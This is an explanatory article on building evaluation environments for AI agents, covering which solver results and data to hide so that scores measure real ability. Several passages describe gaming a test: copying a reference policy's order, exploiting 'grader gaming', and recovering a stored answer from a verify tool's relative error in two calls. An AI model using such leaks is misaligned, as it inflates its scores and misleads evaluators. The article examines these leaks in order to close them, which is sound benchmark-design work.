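# Withholding solver results and raw data from AI agents in evaluation environments

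## What an evaluation environment shows and hides

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a situation, calls a tool, reads the reply and repeats this until the task is over. Developers test how well an agent does some kind of work by putting it in an evaluation environment, a program that stands in for the workplace. The program keeps the state of the task, gives the agent its tools, and passes the result to a grader, a program or model that scores it. Such environments now exist for writing code, using websites, playing games and many other tasks. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into eight domains.

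An evaluation environment usually contains more than the agent should use. It holds the full problem data and often the output of a solver, a program that computes the best or a feasible solution to a mathematically stated problem, so that the grader can compare the agent's result with it. An agent that gets either may score well without doing the work. Designers therefore let the agent act through domain operations, which are tool calls that match something a practitioner does, such as ordering stock or checking whether a schedule is feasible, and withhold the rest. The practice has no settled name, and work on it uses terms such as "information boundary" and "protocol validity".

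### One order, from request to reply

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), for example, describes a stock-ordering task in which an agent runs the purchasing desk of an electronics importer for 26 weeks and tries to keep total cost down. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the following week. Each unit of demand that the importer can't meet costs $20. Six hidden factors drive the total cost: demand, the health of the cheapest supplier, freight rates, port congestion, the quality of the goods and the state of the Suez Canal. Each factor moves at random between a normal condition and one or more bad ones.

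The simulator, the part of the environment that runs this world, generates all 26 weeks of conditions and readings from a single random seed before the agent acts. Deb and Krishnan call this record an event tape. The agent cannot alter the tape; its orders only affect how much each shock costs.

Each week the agent places its order with one call, `place_order`, giving a supplier, a route, a quantity and a written rationale. Deb and Krishnan print a reply from week 10 of one run, after an order for 28 units through the canal from the cheapest supplier. (A simple ordering rule placed this order, but the language models get replies in the same format.) The simulator reads that week's conditions off the tape, calculates how much the supplier actually ships, serves the customers and records the costs. According to the reply, 27 units arrived and all went to customers, demand was 29, and the shortfall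 of two cost $40. Another 66 units are in transit, there is no queue at the port, and the demand forecast is 28.

The reply leaves out the reason demand is 29 when it is normally about 20. On the tape, a promotion began in week 9 and will end after week 12, so the new order will arrive just too late for it, in week 13. A seasonal rise in demand would produce a similar first reading but could last twice as long, and then 28 units in week 13 would be useful. The test is meant to measure the agent's reasoning as it works out which of the two is happening and orders accordingly.

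Barati and Hu's (2026) *gym-invmgmt*, a simulator for comparing ordering methods, distinguishes the order a controller requests from the order the supply chain can fill given stock and capacity limits. It uses the filled orders to show the controller which goods are incoming. If it used the requests instead, the controller's data would include goods that nobody had shipped.

Neither the solver nor the grader takes part in this exchange. In *STOCKTAKE* a reference policy does the solver's job. Every week it updates an exact probability for each condition of the six factors, samples about 200 possible futures, tries a short menu of orders against them and picks the cheapest. It works from the same weekly readings as the agent. A second and much cruder reference policy tops stock up to about 93 units every week and ignores all the warning signs. The grader puts the agent's cost on a scale between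 the two:

skill = (cost of crude rule − cost of agent) / (cost of crude rule − cost of reference policy)

On one tape the crude rule cost $9,101, the reference policy cost $6,932 on average, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Sonnet 5 therefore saved $562 over the crude rule, or 0.26 of the $2,169 that the reference policy saved. A small language model also grades the written rationales by listing the factors that each one names as a current problem. It gets only the rationale's text and the names of the factors, and its list is compared with the tape afterwards.

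### Four classes of information

The simulator needs nearly all the information to run, so where the program stores a fact matters less than who may receive it. The information in the stock-ordering task falls into four classes, based on who may receive it.

| Class | In the stock-ordering task | How the agent gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the task | Prices, delivery times, the tools, a description in words of the six factors | In the prompt, before week 1 |
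| Obtainable by acting | Sales, stock, port queues, how much of an order shipped; for a fee, the true state of the canal ($30) or of the cheapest supplier ($25) | In replies to tool calls |
| Held by the solver only | The exact probability of each change of condition, the sampled futures, the order the solver would place | Never |
| Held by the grader only | The costs of both reference policies on this tape, the true dates of every shock | Never |

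The information boundary is the rule that determines which facts the agent receives at the start, which it has to obtain by acting, and which it never receives. *ChemWorld* (Qiu, Li and Wang, 2026), a simulated chemistry laboratory, includes this rule explicitly in its program. After every operation, the simulator derives two records from the same new state, a public one for the agent and a complete one for the evaluator. Because the records are separate, an experimenter can change a single hidden law of the chemistry without changing the agent's instructions, tools or instruments.

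An environment can also reveal some of the grading and hide the rest. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent the criteria for success but no access to the detailed scoring formulas or the answer data. In *STOCKTAKE*, the agent knows that it should minimise total cost but not what the reference policies spent.

The contents of each class depend on what the test is meant to measure. *VERAS* (2026), a system for solving operations-research problems, ran on a benchmark that gives agents the complete instance data (the numbers that define one particular problem) and a working solver. The benchmark hides only the evaluator's code and the reference solutions. This makes sense if the test is whether an agent can turn a description in words into a correct mathematical program and run it. But giving the agent at the importer's desk its complete instance data and a solver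 would remove most of its job.

### Full state and partial view

Operations researchers studied agents that must act without access to the full state long before language models existed. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought that work to AI researchers with the example of a robot in an office building. The robot has a map, but the corridors look similar, and its wheels and sensors sometimes fail. The paper's model has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward, and an observation function. The observation function gives the probability of each possible observation, given an action and the state it leads to. People often say that the agent sees "a function of the state", which is close enough if one remembers that observations are probabilistic. The same state can produce different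 readings at different times, and a reading may not identify the state because other states can produce it too.

A single reading is therefore seldom conclusive, and the agent has to keep a running estimate based on everything it has done and seen. In *STOCKTAKE*, for example, ship counts at the canal crash in exactly the same way in a false alarm as in the first week of a real closure. From the warning stage, the canal moves to a real closure with probability 0.50 and to a false alarm with probability 0.20. So if the canal was in the warning stage last week and the counts crash this week, the probability of a real closure is 0.50/0.70, about 71%. The reference policy can calculate this, but the agent can't do so exactly because the prompt describes the ambiguity without giving these probabilities.

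Kaelbling and colleagues don't distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, since in general every action does some of both. For example, an order to the cheapest supplier brings in goods and reveals whether that supplier still ships what it promises. Designers of test environments often do make the distinction. They offer probes, which are operations that return information without advancing the task but usually use up turns or money. The $25 supplier audit is a probe. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also separates probes from decisions, and counts both toward a single limit on turns.

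The environment hides two kinds of fact from the agent. A real purchasing manager wouldn't know some of them either, such as whether a supplier is about to fail, so hiding them is part of the task. Others exist only because someone built a test, such as the reference policy's order for this week. An agent that saw that order would have information that no real importer has.

### When a score supports a claim

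This care is needed because people use scores to infer what an agent can do. A high score on the stock-ordering task is supposed to mean that the agent can read noisy signs and order well. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) splits that inference into two conditions. Task validity requires that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity requires that the grader gives a positive result if and only if the agent succeeds at the task. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for scientific visualisation, uses the same two conditions.

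An equivalence can fail in either direction. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) concentrate on the failure that occurs when an agent is given too much. They argue that a score supports a claim about an ability only if the protocol keeps that ability necessary for success, and they built an audit for such failures. If the importer's desk had one more tool, `recommend_order`, which returned the reference policy's choice for the week, an agent could call it 26 times, copy the answer each time and score close to 1. That score would not show whether the agent understood ports and suppliers.

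Some evaluations deliberately give the agent a recommendation. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) includes an agent that receives the order suggested by a standard stock rule and may override it. The score then measures the agent and the rule together, and it may not be much higher than the agent's score alone. *SabreAgent* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.54 with such a recommendation and 0.49 without, while GPT-5 Mini scored 0.46 either way. The recommendation may have helped so little because the rule is only a heuristic. Scores with and without a recommendation look alike but support different claims, so readers need to know what the agent received.

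*STOCKTAKE* sets zero at the score of its crude rule, which ignores every warning sign. This is a neat way to make agents use the signs if they are to score above zero, but it doesn't fully guarantee that they must. The rule aims at about 93 units because average demand is 20 a week, and Deb and Krishnan picked tapes with plenty of trouble on them. Another rule that ignores the signs but has a different target might do better on some of those tapes and earn a positive score.

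### Shortcuts, broken rules and memorised answers

A shortcut is a way to score without taking the intended route, and it may or may not break a rule. Calling `recommend_order` would break none, because the designer provided the tool. Shao and colleagues illustrate this with everyday programming. An agent that repairs software is expected to read the project's files, but if they include the official fix, reading it changes what the score measures. Saving results for reuse is ordinary good practice, but in a speed test the agent may reuse work from the warm-up run, which makes the measured time meaningless.

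Conversely, an agent may open a file that its instructions put off limits but not use it. Shao and colleagues would not count the resulting score as misleading, although a developer who cares about obedience would want to know that the agent opened the file. Whether the agent behaved well is a separate question from whether the measurement is sound, and withholding information mainly addresses the second.

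NIST, the US standards institute, sorts the cases by mechanism instead. It uses "solution contamination" for cases where a model finds information that improperly reveals the solution, such as an online walkthrough of a hacking exercise, and "grader gaming" for cases where a model exploits a gap in the automated scoring. Either may or may not break a rule, depending on what the instructions forbid.

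Memorised training data is an older problem, and the information boundary doesn't protect against it, because a model that learned the answer in training doesn't need any fact to cross the boundary during the test. Fresh instances do help. Deb and Krishnan argue that their tapes cannot occur in training data because they are generated from a seed. That seems right for models trained before the release, but the tapes are now public, so the argument weakens for later models. The better protection is that anyone can generate new tapes from new seeds with almost no effort.

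### Too much and too little

If the environment shows too much, the agent can skip the reasoning, and its score no longer supports the claim that it has the ability being tested. Hiding too much can cause an agent that has the ability to fail. For example, if the weekly report omits the list of incoming shipments, the stock-ordering task becomes partly a test of bookkeeping. Without the port readings, the agent can only place a sensible order by luck.

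Some designers check that their tasks can be solved. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on altered websites, requires at least one executable solution path under each of its six conditions, and its developers revise or discard tasks that no longer have one. This is a minimum requirement, because a path can exist that even a good reasoner could not find from the information provided.

*STOCKTAKE* shows how hard it is to balance showing and hiding information, even for designers who thought about it a lot. Four language models named 84–88% of the hidden problems in their rationales, usually in the week the problems began, yet their average skill ranged from 0.62 down to −0.23. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models recognize the problems but respond to them badly. They can argue this because the reference policy gets no readings that the agent lacks. However, the reference policy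 does get the exact odds, including the 0.85 probability that port congestion persists from one week to the next. The agent never receives that number, although how much to order through a congested port depends on how long congestion tends to last. Some of the apparently bad decisions may therefore result from missing knowledge, as Deb and Krishnan partly acknowledge when they disclose the asymmetry. Printing the odds in the prompt would remove the doubt, but it would also give the agent part of what it now has to judge for itself.

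## Solver results that give the answer away

In the stock-ordering task, the reference policy produces only one thing that an agent could copy, an order for the week. Solvers usually return the best plan and many figures about it, some of which answer questions that a test might want an agent to reason about. If a designer hides the plan but leaves these figures in a tool's reply, the reply may still give away most of the answer.

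### A workshop with two products

This is easiest to see in a linear program, a problem in which the objective and every limit are sums of the decisions, each multiplied by a fixed number. Suppose a workshop makes x chairs and y tables a day. A chair earns 3 and a table earns 5, in hundreds of dollars. A chair takes one hour of upholstery, a table takes two hours of polishing, and assembly takes three hours for a chair and two for a table. The workshop has 4 hours of upholstery, 12 of polishing and 18 of assembly. Its owner therefore wants to

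maximise 3x + 5y

subject to x ≤ 4, 2y ≤ 12 and 3x + 2y ≤ 18, with x and y not negative.

The best plan is 2 chairs and 6 tables, which earns 36. It uses all the polishing and assembly hours and leaves two hours of upholstery idle. (Fractions are allowed for now, so the workshop can finish half a table today and the rest tomorrow.)

Suppose a test asks which department should get an extra hour. Upholstery already has idle hours, so another hour there adds nothing. An extra hour of polishing allows half a table more, worth 2.5. But half a table also needs an hour of assembly, which has to be taken from the chairs. That means a third of a chair less, a loss of 1, so the net gain is 1.5. An extra hour of assembly allows a third of a chair more, a gain of 1. The hour should therefore go to polishing.

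Along with the plan, a solver returns the dual values, also called shadow prices, which here are 0, 1.5 and 1. Each is the rate at which the best attainable profit changes when one limit is relaxed slightly. An agent that sees these values picks the largest and skips the reasoning in the previous paragraph. Without them, it has to reason or experiment with whatever operations it has, for example by asking for the best profit with 13 hours of polishing and subtracting the original best profit.

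If an environment hides the plan and the profit but reports the dual values, an agent that knows the capacities can work out both with school algebra. Multiplying each dual value by the hours available and adding the results gives 0 × 4 + 1.5 × 12 + 1 × 18 = 36, the best profit. No plan can earn more, because 3x + 5y equals 1.5 × (2y) + 1 × (3x + 2y), and the two brackets can't exceed 12 and 18. A positive dual value means that the department is fully used, so 2y = 12 and 3x + 2y = 18, which gives 6 tables and 2 chairs.

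### What else a solver returns

Solvers differ in what they report and what they call it. *pyoptexplain* (Fellahi, 2026) describes a software library that collects these results from several solvers, including dual values, reduced costs, slacks, ranges and sets of conflicting constraints. The table applies the main ones to the workshop.

| Solver result | In the workshop | Task it would settle |
|---|---|---|
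| Best plan | 2 chairs, 6 tables | What to make |
| Objective value | 36 | What the best plan earns; whether to go on looking for a better one |
| Dual values | 0, 1.5, 1 | Which department to extend, and what an extra hour is worth |
| Reduced cost | −0.5 for a new cabinet | Whether to add a product, and how much more it would have to earn |
| Slacks | 2, 0 and 0 idle hours | Where the bottlenecks are; what the owner can cut at no cost |
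| Ranges | Polishing: 6 to 18 hours; assembly: 12 to 24 | How far each dual value holds if nothing else changes |
| Bound | No plan earns more than 36 | How far a given plan is from the best |
| Minimal conflict set | 3 chairs, 5 tables, the assembly limit | Why the workshop can't fill an order |

The cabinet in the table would earn 4 and take one hour of polishing and three of assembly. Those hours are worth 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 at the dual values, so each cabinet would lower the profit by 0.5. Bounds matter most in large problems with whole-number decisions, where a solver may stop early and report the best plan it has found, along with a ceiling on what any plan could achieve. A minimal conflict set is a group of constraints that no plan can satisfy together, but that a plan could satisfy if any one of them were removed. For example, an order for 3 chairs and 5 tables needs 19 hours of assembly,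 but only 18 are available.

Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues (2025) built OptiChat, an assistant that answers questions from people using an optimisation model that someone else wrote. Some questions are about sensitivity, such as how a seasonal swing in customer orders would affect profit. OptiChat looks up the dual value of the orders constraint and replies that each unit of lost orders costs $86.3. If the model has no solution, OptiChat makes selected limits adjustable, uses the solver to find the smallest total adjustment that works, and might reply that the first facility needs at least 50 more units of capacity. The language model (GPT-4) mostly has to recognise the type of question, call the right function and put the result into words. A test designer who wants an agent to do the analysis itself could use OptiChat's functions as a list of things to withhold.

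### Questions that the dual values answer wrongly

If the owner doubles the polishing capacity from 12 hours to 24, the dual value of 1.5 suggests a gain of 18, but the true gain is 9. Each extra hour of polishing takes an hour of assembly away from the chairs, and at 18 hours of polishing no chairs are left. The workshop then makes 9 tables, earns 45 and has no use for the other six hours. If the owner instead adds 12 hours of assembly and leaves polishing at 12, the gain is 6 rather than the suggested 12.

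Extending both departments by 12 hours gains the full 30, because the workshop can then make 2 chairs and 12 tables. So the dual values overstate the gain from each extension alone but correctly give the gain from both together. An agent with only the three numbers can't tell these cases apart. It needs the ranges or an understanding of how the departments depend on each other. OptiChat uses dual values only for small changes. For a larger change, such as a 10% cut in an emissions limit, it changes the model and solves it again.

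Dual values can also give wrong predictions when decisions must be whole numbers. If the workshop can only sell finished furniture, a thirteenth hour of polishing is worth nothing because it doesn't complete a seventh table, and a nineteenth hour of assembly is worth nothing either. Two extra hours of polishing gain 2 (7 tables and 1 chair, earning 38), while the dual value predicts 3. The rates of 1.5 and 1 apply to the version that allows fractions. OptiChat therefore answers sensitivity questions from dual values only when the model has no integer variables.

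Fellahi warns that a request for a dual value can return an error, a meaningless zero, or a figure that depends on the solver. Correct solvers can also return different values. If the workshop has exactly 18 hours of polishing, an extra hour adds nothing to the optimal value, but losing an hour lowers it by 1.5. A solver may then return 0 for polishing and 2.5 for assembly, or 1.5 and 1, and both pairs are valid. A grader that stores only one pair would mark the other wrong.

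### Prices that are dual values

Some dual values are public. In many electricity markets the price differs from place to place. PowerZoo's *Power Systems Primer for ML Researchers*, the guide to a collection of simulated power grids, defines the locational price as the dual value of the power balance at one point of the grid. It is the amount by which the total cost of supply would rise if demand at that point rose by one megawatt. The formula is

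price at point i = λ + Σₖ μₖ · PTDFₖ,ᵢ

where λ is the general price of energy, μₖ is the dual value of the limit on line k, and PTDFₖ,ᵢ measures how much a change in power at point i changes the flow on that line. Lines with spare capacity have a dual value of zero and drop out.

For example, suppose town A has a large power plant that produces at $20 per megawatt-hour, town B has one that produces at $50, and the only line between them is full. One more megawatt-hour costs $20 in A but $50 in B, because the line can't carry any more power from A. The $30 difference is the dual value of the line's capacity, since one more megawatt of capacity would replace $50 power with $20 power.

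PowerZoo gives signals derived from these prices to agents that run batteries, and the agents have to learn when to buy and sell. Real battery operators see such prices, so hiding them would make the task artificial. PowerZoo also has dispatch tasks, in which agents decide how much each generator produces and the solver's cheapest dispatch is the baseline. In these tasks, prices from the solved problem would reveal most of the answer. If running costs per megawatt-hour are constant, a generator that costs less than the local price should run at full output, and one that costs more should produce as little as it can. The agent would only have to work out the output of generators whose cost equals the price.

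### Choosing the answer before the problem

Most benchmark makers write a problem first and then get the reference solution from a solver or a person. Ren, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A2utoLPBench*, start with the answer. Their generator draws a plan x, a table A of how much each product uses of each resource, and a positive dual value λ for every resource. It then calculates the capacities as b = Ax and the profits as c = Aᵀλ. The plan x must be optimal, for the same reason that 36 was the most the workshop could earn. For any other feasible plan x′,

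cᵀx′ = λᵀAx′ ≤ λᵀb = cᵀx.

The best value is known without calling a solver. As a check, Ren and colleagues ran one on all 256 problems in their first release, and its answer matched the known value every time. New seeds produce new problems, as in *STOCKTAKE*.

Given the workshop's plan and dual values, this recipe would return the profits of 3 and 5 and the capacities of 12 and 18. It would set upholstery to 2 hours instead of 4, because it sets every capacity to exactly what the plan uses. The problems therefore never contain an idle resource, so asking an agent about slacks would be pointless. The actual generator also draws every dual value from between 0.5 and 3, so it would never produce upholstery's dual value of zero.

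All eight released sizes have at least as many constraints as variables, so an agent that knows how the generator works can treat the limits as equations and solve them for the plan without optimising anything. This shortcut helps little when the agent can call a solver, but it would matter if someone used the generator to test reasoning without one. The dual values the generator draws would also make a poor answer key for the four smallest sizes. Those have more constraints than variables, so many other sets of dual values fit equally well.

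A language model turns the numbers into a word problem that states every coefficient. The agent writes a program that calls a solver, and the grader accepts the printed value if it is within 1% of the best value. So the agent gets all the instance data and a solver, as in the benchmark that *VERAS* ran on, and the environment is meant to withhold only the result.

DeepSeek-V4 solved every problem with up to 10 variables and 12 constraints, about 95% of the medium-sized ones, and 8.3% of those with 40 variables and 40 constraints. At this largest size, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 solved 91.7% of the problems whose text it had written itself, but none of the four models tested, including DeepSeek-V4, solved any whose text DeepSeek-V4 had written. The solver does the optimising in every case, so the failures probably come from errors in copying 1,600 coefficients out of a long text. Ren and colleagues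 conclude that at large sizes the style of the text matters more than which model solves the problem.

The value that the benchmark withholds can leak through one of its tools. The manual for agents lists a `verify` call, which compares a proposed answer with the stored one and returns whether it is correct, along with the relative error. Suppose the best value is 36 and the agent submits 30. The relative error is 6/36, or about 0.167, so the agent can work out that the best value is either 36 or about 25.7. A second call shows which is correct, and the agent has the answer without reading the problem. The published scores don't appear to depend on this, because in those runs the models wrote programs and the test harness checked the output. Anyone who connects an agent to the full set of tools should remove the relative error from the reply.

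### Handing over the dual values

*OR-Space* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately gives agents the dual values in one of its three tasks. It turns each of 100 optimisation problems from an existing benchmark into a set of folders with business documents, data files and code. In the Build task, the agent writes the mathematical model from the documents and data without seeing the reference formulation. In Revise, it gets the old code and a changed requirement, but not the revised reference model. In Explain, it also gets the solver's records, including logs, dual values and slacks, and answers questions about them.

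The questions require more than looking up a number. One template asks what a dual value means and what follows if the limit changes by one unit. It starts as a multiple-choice question with three designed wrong options. The first would be correct if decisions could be fractional, but it ignores whole-number decisions or the range over which the dual value holds. The second misuses technical vocabulary, and the third reverses the direction of the effect. For the workshop, "an extra hour of polishing earns $150" would be a wrong option of the first kind if the owner sells only finished tables. Zhou and colleagues then make the question open-ended, and a judge model checks the answer for an exact number, the right variable or constraint, and the causal link.

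OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest on Explain, with 86.52 out of 100, though it built a correct model for only 59 of the 100 problems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro built the most correct models, 72, and scored 73.00 on Explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro revised 69 models correctly but scored only 32.22 on Explain. Across the 20 AI models, Build scores had a correlation of 0.82 with Revise scores but only 0.16 with Explain scores.

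So the questions remained hard for many AI models that had the dual values in front of them, and skill at building optimization models was a poor predictor of skill at explaining them. The second finding is a bit less certain than the correlation suggests, because a judge model does part of the marking and some of the very low scores may partly reflect how an AI model phrases its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, revised 66 optimization models correctly but scored 13.79 on Explain.

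### Handing over the conflict

In *Solver-in-the-Loop*, Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2026) give the agent conflict sets because they want to test repair. They take linear programs that have a solution and break them, for instance by reversing an inequality, so that no plan satisfies all the constraints. The agent starts with a description of the problem, the broken code, the solver's infeasible status and a minimal conflict set. It can ask for slacks, or relax, rewrite or drop a constraint. After each repair, the solver runs again and computes a new conflict set if the problem is still infeasible.

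In one example, a factory can make at most 100 units of three products in total, but it has to make at least 60 of the first and 50 of the second. The conflict set contains the limit on the total and both minimums. A conflict set shows which constraints conflict, but not which one to relax. Here the intended repair lowers the minimum of 50 to 40, although raising the limit to 110 or lowering the minimum of 60 to 50 would also work. The sensible choice depends on the business. Chen and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant that can't reach a purity of 99%. Changing the chemical reaction is usually impractical, but the plant may be able to negotiate a lower purity with its partners.

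Ao and colleagues also made some problems in which the conflict set contains only a symptom of the error, and others in which repairing one conflict exposes another. An 8-billion-parameter model they trained for the task repaired 95.3% of the problems within five steps. The best of 22 general models, all of which have since been superseded, repaired 86.2%. Every model repaired more than 90% of errors of the four simplest kinds, where the conflict sets are small. On the two hardest kinds, the trained model repaired 89.1% and the general models 68.3%.

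These repair rates may overstate how well the agents understood the problems. Because a conflict set is minimal, dropping any one member breaks that conflict. A short program that always deleted the first member of the current set would probably make many of these problems solvable without any understanding of the business.

Ao and colleagues know that lucky repairs happen, and they also score the diagnosis, as the share of the conflict set that the agent names. But the agent receives that set at the start, so it could score 100% by copying it out. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 50.1%, the highest among the general models in the main results, and the trained model scored 62.4%. In the factory example, the trained model names only the constraint it is about to change. This is arguably the best diagnosis, but it scores only one out of three. Agents may therefore score lower for identifying a cause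 than for repeating the list.

The paper's second benchmark does withhold the solution. An agent has to order stock once, before it knows demand. In one case, each unit costs $50 and sells for $55, each unsold unit brings back $5, and demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20. A known formula gives the best order as 74.4 units. GPT-5 mini ordered 95, much too close to the average. The agent gets all the data here, but showing it the formula's result would leave nothing to test.

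What to withhold thus depends on the ability being tested. A conflict set would ruin a test of whether an agent can find out why an order is impossible, but it is a reasonable starting point for a test of repair, since a working analyst would get it from the solver. Dual values would ruin the question about the extra hour in the workshop, while questions about what they mean can hardly do without them. Hiding them also achieves little if the agent has the full instance data and its own solver, because it can then compute them itself. (Whether to test agents without a solver at all is partly a matter of realism.)

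### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how much access to dual values changes an agent's score. A controlled experiment would keep the problems, tools and instructions the same and vary only whether the replies contain dual values, but none seems to have been published. The case for hiding dual values so far rests on arguments like the workshop example and on evidence about other kinds of hidden information.

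That evidence is mixed. The recommended orders in *SabreAgent*'s inventory tests helped one AI model slightly and the other not at all. OR-Space compares agents that revise an optimization model using only the old code with agents that also get a formal mathematical statement. With the solver Gurobi, the statement raised the average success rate from 57.4% to 64.8%, and stronger AI models gained about twice as much as weaker ones. With another solver, HiGHS, the average fell from 52.1% to 48.6%. Extra information can evidently help or hurt, depending on the AI model and the rest of the set-up.

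Dual values should help an agent that has to say what one more hour of polishing is worth. They could mislead the agent if the owner plans to add twelve hours and the agent simply multiplies 12 by the dual value of 1.5. The experiment should include both questions, because an agent that relies only on the dual values would get the first one right but wrongly answer 18 to the second.

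## Instance data that must be obtained through operations

An agent with a solver and the complete instance data can compute the withheld results itself, so some designers also withhold part of the data. The evaluation environment holds all the numbers, and the agent has to obtain the ones it needs through domain operations.

In September 2026, Shen and colleagues at Alibaba and Georgia Tech published a method for producing such environments. Their system, VHD-Play, generated 3,300 of them, mostly from textbook problems in operations research.

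### A warehouse with unreliable forecasts

In one of these environments, the agent runs a hardware warehouse for six days and orders servo motors, optical encoders and thermal units. A single truck brings at most six units a day, and each day with an order costs a fixed 37.69. Unsold units cost money to store, and the warehouse pays a penalty for demand it can't meet. Each product has a sticker with daily demand forecasts, which may be misleading. The forecast on the encoder sticker is 1, 5, 2, 5, 1, 2, while the true demand is 2, 3, 3, 4, 2, 2.

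The agent has four kinds of operation. Catalogue calls return prices, costs, current stock and stickers. A probe of one product returns its true demand for all six days. Decision calls place orders, and a clock call ends the day, after which the environment serves the customers and updates the stock. The agent also has some helper tools, for example to calculate storage costs. A helper that used the hidden demand in its calculations could leak it. The agent can also run Python code, but the code cannot access the environment's internal data.

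In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), the agent probes the environment by entering numbers that describe a situation. The environment returns what each available action would earn in that situation, for instance 0.94 for one action and a loss for each of the other three. It also displays a running count of the probes next to the agent's earnings.

### From a solved problem to a set of tools

Shen and colleagues set the scoring rule before they build the environment. A program first samples the numbers of a standard problem, which for the warehouse are the demand, prices, costs and capacities. A solver then finds the highest profit possible with full knowledge of these numbers, 45.01. The program also calculates the profit of a default policy that relies on the stickers and never probes, 22.74. These two values determine the scoring rule. Designers usually build an environment first and then write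 a grader for it, so they have to check afterwards that the two agree.

The next step is to turn the problem into a program. Orders become changes in stock, the truck's capacity becomes a limit the program enforces, and the objective becomes a running total of profit. Some of this code is reusable, and a language model called the setter writes the rest.

The setter also wraps the program in tools. Given all the numbers and a passage from a real document, it writes a story, a database, at least ten tools and the agent's instructions. With other numbers and passages, it turned a vehicle-routing problem into delivering geography kits to remote schools, and a knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within given limits) into stocking a display shelf at a wheelchair-basketball centre.

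Language models make mistakes in code, and a mistake here could mean that the stored optimum belongs to a different problem from the one the agent faces. The last step is therefore an admission test. The environment has to run without errors, and the default policy has to earn a plausible amount. For most types of problem, a replay program also carries out the known best plan in the new environment and has to earn the stored optimum, within a small tolerance. The system regenerates or rejects any environment that fails. About two-thirds of the admitted environments passed on the setter's first attempt, and each cost between one and three cents.

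The replay shows that the best plan works, but not that an agent can discover it, because the replay program has the true demand from the start. None of the three requirements tests for leaks. The setter has every hidden number when it writes the story and the tools, so anyone who uses this method should check that none of those numbers appears in the text the agent reads before it probes.

### Scores relative to full information

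The score places the agent's result u on a scale between the default policy's result u₀ and the optimum u*:

score = clip((u − u₀) / (u* − u₀)) to the range 0 to 1

For example, if the default policy earns 20, the agent earns 32 and the optimum is 36, the score is 12/16 = 0.75. Clipping turns every negative value into 0, so an agent that does slightly worse than the default policy gets the same score as one that does much worse.

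The workshop that makes chairs and tables shows how the default policy reduces profit. Suppose its hours are public, but the price list wrongly gives profits of 5 for a chair and 3 for a table. The best plan based on those figures is 4 chairs and 3 tables. The true profits are 3 and 5, so this plan earns 27, while the best plan earns 36. An agent that trusts the list scores 0, and one that probes both products and then solves the problem correctly scores 1.

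The reference policy in *STOCKTAKE* uses the same weekly readings as the agent, but the optimum u* assumes full knowledge. An agent that starts without the data may be unable to achieve u*, depending on what the probes can reveal and when. In the warehouse, three probes on the first morning reveal all the hidden demand, so a good planner can then earn 45.01.

In other tasks, the agent learns the relevant data only after it has to decide. Suppose an agent gets an offer of $60 and must accept or refuse it before seeing a second offer, which is equally likely to be $100 or $20. It earns $60 on average whether it accepts or refuses. Someone who knew both offers in advance would average $80, because they could wait for the $100 when it was coming and take the $60 otherwise. Shen and colleagues include a longer version of this task and point out that no agent can be sure of reaching the task's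 upper reference.

The gap between a full-information optimum and what an agent can achieve without that information can be large. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) describes a simulated coding task with hidden variables, some of which no available move reveals. A controller that knows the hidden variables needs 18.82 minutes per task, while one that tracks their probabilities needs about 27.9. A language model that chose its moves by quick judgement needed 32.96. On a scale where 32.96 minutes is 0 and 18.82 is 1, the controller that tracks probabilities scores only 0.36, mostly because it lacks information. Scores against a full-information optimum are therefore better for comparing agents on the same tasks than for judging how close an agent came to the best it could have done with the information available.

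### What a probe costs

If probes carry no penalty, the agent can begin by reading all the hidden data, which then differ little from data in a file. Penalizing each probe makes the agent decide what is worth knowing.

One of Shen and colleagues' tasks asks the agent to choose one of 14 candidates of unknown value, and each inspection has its own fee. In one run, an untrained model found the candidate it eventually chose, worth 93.29, after two cheap inspections. It then inspected the other twelve to make sure, paid 134 in total and ended with a loss of 40.71. The default policy for this task also inspects everything, so the model scored 0. After training, the same model stopped after eight inspections, which cost 27, and scored 0.799.

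In most of the other tasks, a probe uses only one turn. Turns were probably seldom scarce, since the trained model finished half its episodes within 31 turns and the limit was 1,000. It therefore makes sense to probe everything before the first decision. In one task, the untrained model wrote that it needed to probe the items, but it looked at only four of the eight before it started buying. It had spent nearly all its budget by the time the most valuable item reached its peak.

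Three problem types cap the number of probes. In one, which asks where to open facilities, the agent may probe only 60% of the items. The trained model scored between 0.54 and 0.65 on these three types, and between 0.66 and 0.84 on three others that had no cap. None of the six types were in its training data. The cap may explain part of the difference, because an agent that can't learn all the costs may not be able to score 1. But the mathematical problems also differ, so the comparison can't show whether the cap had an effect.

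In the simulated laboratory of *ChemWorld*, the agent can't read the properties of the materials and has to infer them from instruments. Measurements use up more than turns, because each task also limits the sample, the instrument uses and the simulated time. Qiu and colleagues report one agent run of 15 actions, which used all four permitted measurements, 0.85 ml of the 1 ml sample and 78% of the time. They ran it to check that an agent could work through the interface, so it isn't evidence of how well agents manage these limited resources.

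A failed operation in *ChemWorld* can use up resources, but it doesn't change the materials or the random noise in later readings. An agent therefore can't get more favourable noise by repeatedly submitting invalid operations.

The hidden properties also limit what an agent can gain from memory. In one pair of worlds, Qiu and colleagues kept the electrolytes' names but swapped two hidden profiles that determine their behavior. The same sequence of actions then produced less of the desired product. An agent that remembered which electrolyte worked best in the first world could easily choose wrongly in the second unless it measured again. Nobody seems to have run agents on such pairs yet.

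### Missing data or many steps

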